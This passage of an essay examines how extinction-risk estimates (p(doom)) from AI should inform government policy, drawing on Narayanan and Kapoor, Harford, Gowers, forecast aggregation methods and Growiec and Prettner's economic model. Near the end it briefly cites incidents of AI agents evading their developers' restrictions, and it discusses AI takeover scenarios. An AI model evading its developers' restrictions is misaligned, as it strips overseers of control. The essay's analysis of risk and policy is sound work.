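A government has to explain its decisions because people can't ignore its laws the way they can ignore a tip on a horse race. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. For example, a government that stopped companies from releasing AI models openly would have to justify the loss to everyone who benefits from those models, and it could not do so by citing a forecaster's unexplained 10% estimate of the risk.

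Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to extinction forecasts as research, or to companies using them privately. They support forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. They think people can usefully forecast AI's test results or its effects on jobs, because these questions are settled often enough to show who forecasts them well. But a question's wording can make a forecast look more important than it is. Forecasters on the platform Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure, but only because the question defined parity as doing well in exams in mathematics, physics and computer science.

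They want governments to choose AI policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk.

### The dispute of September 2026

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning about extinction, and Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, responded publicly, according to a Bloomberg article republished by Insider.gr. Hubinger wrote that he and others earnestly believe AI could kill all humans, and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade."

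Some critics objected more to the number than to the warning. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) argues that when someone with Hubinger's job title says "10%", the public assumes it is an expert estimate. Epidemiologists could compare COVID-19 with earlier outbreaks, but no field has a track record of predicting extinction by AI. Gold accepts that private credences can help people compare beliefs, but he wants employees of AI companies to explain publicly how things could go wrong without giving a number.

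In *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026), Amanda Shendruk calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, says in The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) that predictions vary widely "because we are clueless". She also thinks the superforecasters' low figures are probably closer to the truth, but that is hard to know if everyone is clueless. Her argument about responsibility is stronger. She says the executives who decide how much risk to take are mostly gambling with other people's lives.

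Leaving out the number would bring back the confusion Kent found over "serious possibility", but people can misunderstand numbers too. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, once described her view as techno-optimistic because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect a techno-optimist's figure to be about a thousand times lower. They think experts express vague fears as precise numbers, which policymakers then interpret as vague fears again.

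### Harford's objection and Gowers's attempt

In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist and columnist Tim Harford (2026) asks whether swapping estimates is a good way to begin a serious conversation about AI. He retells a story about planners at a large manufacturer of mainframe computers who carefully forecast world demand for computing power but did not think about what kind of machine would supply it. They could have forecast demand perfectly and still not foreseen that customers would buy laptops and games consoles.

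A correct p(doom) could be just as unhelpful. A government that knew the risk was 10% still wouldn't know whether to prepare for engineered viruses or for AI systems that seize power. This is a good objection to a bare number, but it applies less to estimates like Carlsmith's, which give a probability for each step in a particular scenario.

In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers explains that he joined the scientific advisory panel of a new Mathematical AI Safety Institute to form his own view, because he didn't know how worried he ought to be. He had avoided the subject partly because he feared what he might conclude. He wondered how he could look his young grandson in the face if he came to believe there was a 30% chance of AI killing everyone within five years and didn't make a big effort to prevent it.

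Gowers sorts the arguments into layers. The bottom layer contains people's first thoughts about the question, the next contains the standard replies, and so on. He realised that his own reasons for not worrying had mostly come from the bottom layer. He still considers himself far too uncertain to persuade anyone of a particular position, but he hopes that people who dismiss the risk will at least find out what the replies are.

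Gowers also gives a reason to act that doesn't require a settled p(doom). If mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation. This argument depends on how much their work changes the risk, and the overall estimate only limits how large that change can be. Someone who puts the risk at 0.12% could accept the 0.1-point figure only if they believed that mathematicians can remove nearly all of the risk.

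### Deciding without an estimate

People who defend the estimates reply that governments can't avoid estimating the risk. Suppose a town council can spend £1 million on a barrier that would prevent a £50 million flood. If it refuses because the barrier isn't worth the money, it is treating the chance of a flood as below 2%, even if nobody mentions a probability. A government deciding whether to delay an AI model is in the same position. If it ignores the published estimates, it will rely on its officials' unstated guesses, which nobody can examine or correct.

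Governments may soon face such decisions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert on its panel gives a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

A doctoral researcher who works on AI risk, commenting on Gary Marcus's newsletter, suggests first working out how high the risk would have to be for a policy to be worthwhile. People then only need to agree on whether the risk is above or below that threshold, which is much easier than agreeing on a number. If the threshold is 2%, someone at 5% and someone at 40% can support the same policy. Other fields already use such thresholds. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years is "intolerable" under many risk management frameworks.

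The council might have other reasons for refusing, such as a promise to let residents vote on large projects. Its refusal would then reveal little about what it thinks of the flood risk. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about legitimacy is of this kind, and the reply does not refute it. But their argument concerns the reasons a government must give, and a government that does nothing about a serious danger also owes people reasons.

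Aryeh Englander makes a similar point in a comment on the original AI Snake Oil essay. If forecasts are too unreliable to justify restricting AI, he asks, how can Narayanan and Kapoor be confident that restrictions are unnecessary and would probably make things worse? He agrees that policies should do some good even if the risk is negligible, but thinks they should also do good if it is high. Putting the burden of proof on one side works best when a government can correct its mistakes later. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that by the time there is concrete evidence of an existential risk, it may be too late.

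Liron Shapira replies in Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) that Narayanan and Kapoor misunderstand Bayesian reasoning. For a Bayesian, an event can have a probability even if nothing like it has ever happened. This only partly answers Narayanan and Kapoor, who largely accept that one-off events can have probabilities but object to the quality of these particular estimates. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at Metaculus, argues more practically that published forecasts let people see who is consistently right about AI progress, and that a government can use them alongside scenarios. Combining the two would also answer much of Harford's objection.

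Another reader of the essay raised a harder problem, which is that p(doom) doesn't tell a policymaker how much a measure would reduce the risk. For an asteroid, scientists can estimate the chance of disaster if nobody intervenes. AI has no such baseline, because companies try to make their systems controllable anyway in order to sell them. It helps somewhat to state what response an estimate assumes. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), Paul Christiano puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly even if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can, and he thinks they should probably slow down now. He expects the risk to remain exceptionally high even with realistic policies. A second number for that case would show how much he expects those policies to reduce the risk.

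### Ranges instead of single numbers

Someone who thinks any single figure would be arbitrary can give a range instead, such as 0.12% to 20%. Philosophers call this an *imprecise probability* and represent the person's belief as the set of all probabilities in that range. One option is then clearly better than another only if its expected result is better at every probability in the set.

Suppose a measure would halve the risk of a disaster that would cost $100 billion. The measure is worth $60 million if the risk is 0.12% and $10 billion if the risk is 20%.

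| Cost of the measure | Verdict for a range of 0.12% to 20% |
|---|---|
| below $60 million | worth buying |
| $60 million to $10 billion | no verdict |
| above $10 billion | not worth buying |

The range reflects how little is known, but it can't help people decide on measures whose costs fall within a span of more than a hundredfold. People tend to agree about very cheap and very expensive measures, so the disputed ones are likely to fall in the middle. Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for policies that make sense across a range of estimates has the same limitation.

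Adding another rule produces an answer but has drawbacks. A government could plan for the worst case and use 20%, but then whoever gives the highest credible estimate would decide the policy. It could instead choose a point in the middle, but it would then be using a single number again.

The philosopher Adam Elga has pointed out that someone who uses a range of probabilities may also turn down a certain gain. Suppose one bet wins $15 if an event happens and loses $10 if it doesn't, and a second bet has the results reversed. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5. But a person whose range for the event is 10% to 80% finds neither bet clearly good on its own, so they may turn down both.

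New evidence doesn't necessarily narrow a range. If every view in the range implies the same likelihood ratio for the evidence, both ends move equally far in log odds. Someone whose range starts as 0% to 100% will keep that range whatever happens. To narrow a range, a person has to judge that some of the views behind it have predicted events better than others. People with single estimates have to make the same judgement about each other.

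### How to combine 0.12% and 20%

The concerned and skeptical groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study ended at medians of 20% and 0.12%. A minister who respects both groups equally might simply average the two figures, which gives about 10%. Another common method is the geometric mean of the odds, which is the same as the midpoint in log odds:

√(0.0012 × 0.25) ≈ 0.0173

Those odds equal a probability of about 1.7%. The minister's estimate therefore changes by a factor of six depending on the method, even though the evidence is the same.

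The ordinary average is suitable if one of the groups is right and the minister can't tell which. There is then a 50% chance that the risk is 20% and a 50% chance that it is 0.12%, so the overall risk is about 10%. The geometric mean is more suitable if both groups have missed the true figure by similar factors in opposite directions, because their errors should then roughly cancel out.

The geometric mean also gives the same answer whether people combine their estimates before or after they update on new evidence. With a likelihood ratio of 10, it rises to about 15% either way. The ordinary average rises to 53% if the minister combines the estimates first, but only to 36% if each group updates first and the minister then averages the results. The second calculation doesn't account for how the evidence should have changed the minister's trust in each group.

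However, the geometric mean is very sensitive to tiny estimates. One skeptic in the 2023 study put the risk at 0.0000001%, and one concerned participant put it at 30%. The geometric mean of their odds gives about 0.002%. If the skeptic had said 0.00001% instead, which would hardly change that person's outlook, the combined figure would have been ten times higher. A single estimate of exactly zero would make the combined figure zero, whatever the other estimates were.

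Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, uses a geometric approach because he thinks ordinary averages mislead when estimates differ by several orders of magnitude. He arrives at a risk of about 1.6% and concludes that we probably live in a world where it is below 3%. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum version, *Dissolving AI Risk*, thought he was much too confident in this method, and Bates replied that there was also a reasonable case for simple averages. Even if the risk is probably below 3%, a government also has to consider the less likely worlds where it is far higher. For example, a 70% chance that the risk is 1% and a 30% chance that it is 30% give an overall risk of nearly 10%. The ordinary average is therefore usually better for decisions about expected losses, as long as the high estimates deserve the weight they get.

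No method of combining forecasts can correct errors that all the forecasters share. Shendruk writes that combining baseless numbers only produces another baseless number. That is too strong when the forecasters know different things, but people who estimate AI risk have often read the same arguments and one another's figures. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* found that some existing combined forecasts of existential risk differ by more than a factor of ten. Its author relied on a personal estimate instead, putting the risk from AI by 2100 at 50%.

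### Do 1% and 25% call for the same policy?

One skeptic in the 2023 study argued that the disagreement hardly matters in practice, because a 1% risk of catastrophe and a 25% risk call for the same policy. This is plausible for some choices, since few people would board a plane with either chance of crashing. But a patient with a fatal illness might accept a 1% risk of death from an operation that offers a large benefit, and hesitate at 25%.

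Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, work out how much risk is acceptable in return for faster economic growth. They imagine a planner who cares about everyone's welfare and has two options. Without an AI takeover, the economy grows by 1.75% a year forever. With one, it might grow by 30% a year, but there is a probability p that everyone dies immediately. If W₀ is total welfare without the takeover and W₁ is total welfare if the takeover goes well, the planner is indifferent when:

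(1 − p) × W₁ = W₀, so p = 1 − W₀/W₁

In the model, a number called risk aversion measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If it is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, so welfare can rise without limit, but if it is above 1, welfare has a ceiling. The table gives the highest acceptable risk when the planner discounts future welfare by 3% a year.

| Risk aversion | Growth after takeover | Highest acceptable risk | Choice at 1% | Choice at 25% |
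|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 30% | 0.28% | refuse | refuse |
| 1.5 | 10% | 0.18% | refuse | refuse |
| 1 | 30% | 45% | accept | accept |
| 1 | 10% | 19.5% | accept | refuse |
| 1 | 5% | 8.7% | accept | refuse |

The skeptic is right in the first three rows, but the shared policy is to refuse in two of them and accept in the third. In the last two rows the limit falls between 1% and 25%, so the choice depends on the probability. People who agree about the risk can still choose differently if they value extra wealth differently. Growiec and Prettner prefer a risk aversion of 1.5, which fits most studies of how individuals behave, but warn that applying such studies to human extinction is largely unexplored.

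The limit of 0.28% also depends on how far today's living standards are above bare subsistence. The published results match a starting point of about 47,000 times subsistence, as if people consumed $47,000 a year and could survive on $1. If surviving costs $470 a year, the same formula gives a limit of about 6%. That limit lies between 1% and 25%, so the skeptic's claim would fail even with the risk aversion that Growiec and Prettner prefer.

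Estimates from the 2023 study can't go straight into the table, because the model gives the risk once AI has taken over, while the participants gave an overall risk by 2100. Suppose all of the skeptics' 0.12% comes from takeovers. If they think a takeover by 2100 has a 10% chance, the risk given a takeover is 1.2%, well above 0.28%. It would fall below 0.28% only if they put the chance of a takeover above about 43%. So even the median skeptic might refuse if 0.28% is the right limit.

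Growiec and Prettner also ask how much the planner would pay to remove the risk if AI development can't be stopped. With a risk aversion of 1 and growth of 30%, avoiding a 10% chance of immediate extinction is worth 87.5% of all consumption, every year, forever. By the same formula, avoiding a 1% risk is worth about 19% of consumption, and avoiding a 25% risk is worth more than 99%. Growiec and Prettner put current spending on AI safety at close to zero percent of global consumption, far below all of these figures. On this model, the skeptic is right that people who put the risk at 1% and people who put it at 25% should both want to spend much more, but wrong that they should want to spend the same amount. The model doesn't show whether any amount of spending could remove the risk.

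In the model, the planner who turns down an immediate risk of 0.3% would also agree to certain extinction if it came at least 196 years after the takeover, because a discount rate of 3% makes the distant future count for very little. Many people would find that hard to accept. With a rate of 0.2%, extinction would have to come more than 3,500 years after the takeover. A disagreement about how much future generations matter can therefore affect the decision as much as a disagreement about AI.

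### Forecasting harms that people can observe

Philip Tetlock, who led the 2022 tournament, is now involved in the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, which uses AI systems to make forecasts. Harford says they estimate how likely AI is to cause disasters of different sizes, from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives to the death of a tenth of the world's population.

| Death of about a tenth of humanity | By 2030 | By 2050 |
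|---|---|---|
| caused by AI | below 0.5% | below 5% |
| from any cause | no figure given | 8.5% |

Forecasts of smaller disasters are useful because people can see whether the disasters happen and score the forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its human panel similar questions in May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 a single AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. The experts gave a 1% chance that a tenth of humanity will die by 2050 if AI progress is slow, and 5% if it is rapid. The AI systems' figures are broadly similar, though they may partly repeat what human forecasters have published.

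It is less clear what we can learn about large disasters from small ones. Astronomers can extrapolate from small asteroids to big ones because both follow the same physical laws. The panel expected the smaller AI disasters to come mostly from errors in critical infrastructure and from cyberattacks. A power cut caused by faulty software is little evidence of whether AI systems will try to take control. Incidents in which AI agents evade their developers' restrictions are probably more relevant, even when they do little damage, so counting only deaths and financial losses could miss the most informative events.

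People who disagree about p(doom) can also agree on policies triggered by observable harms. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to respond faster to new evidence, and agreeing on the response in advance is one way to do that. For example, a law might require companies to stop training larger models if AI causes a thousand deaths in one event. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.1% might accept this law because they don't expect it ever to apply, while someone at 20% might accept it because they do. But the law wouldn't help if the first serious failure leaves no chance to respond, as Soares fears.
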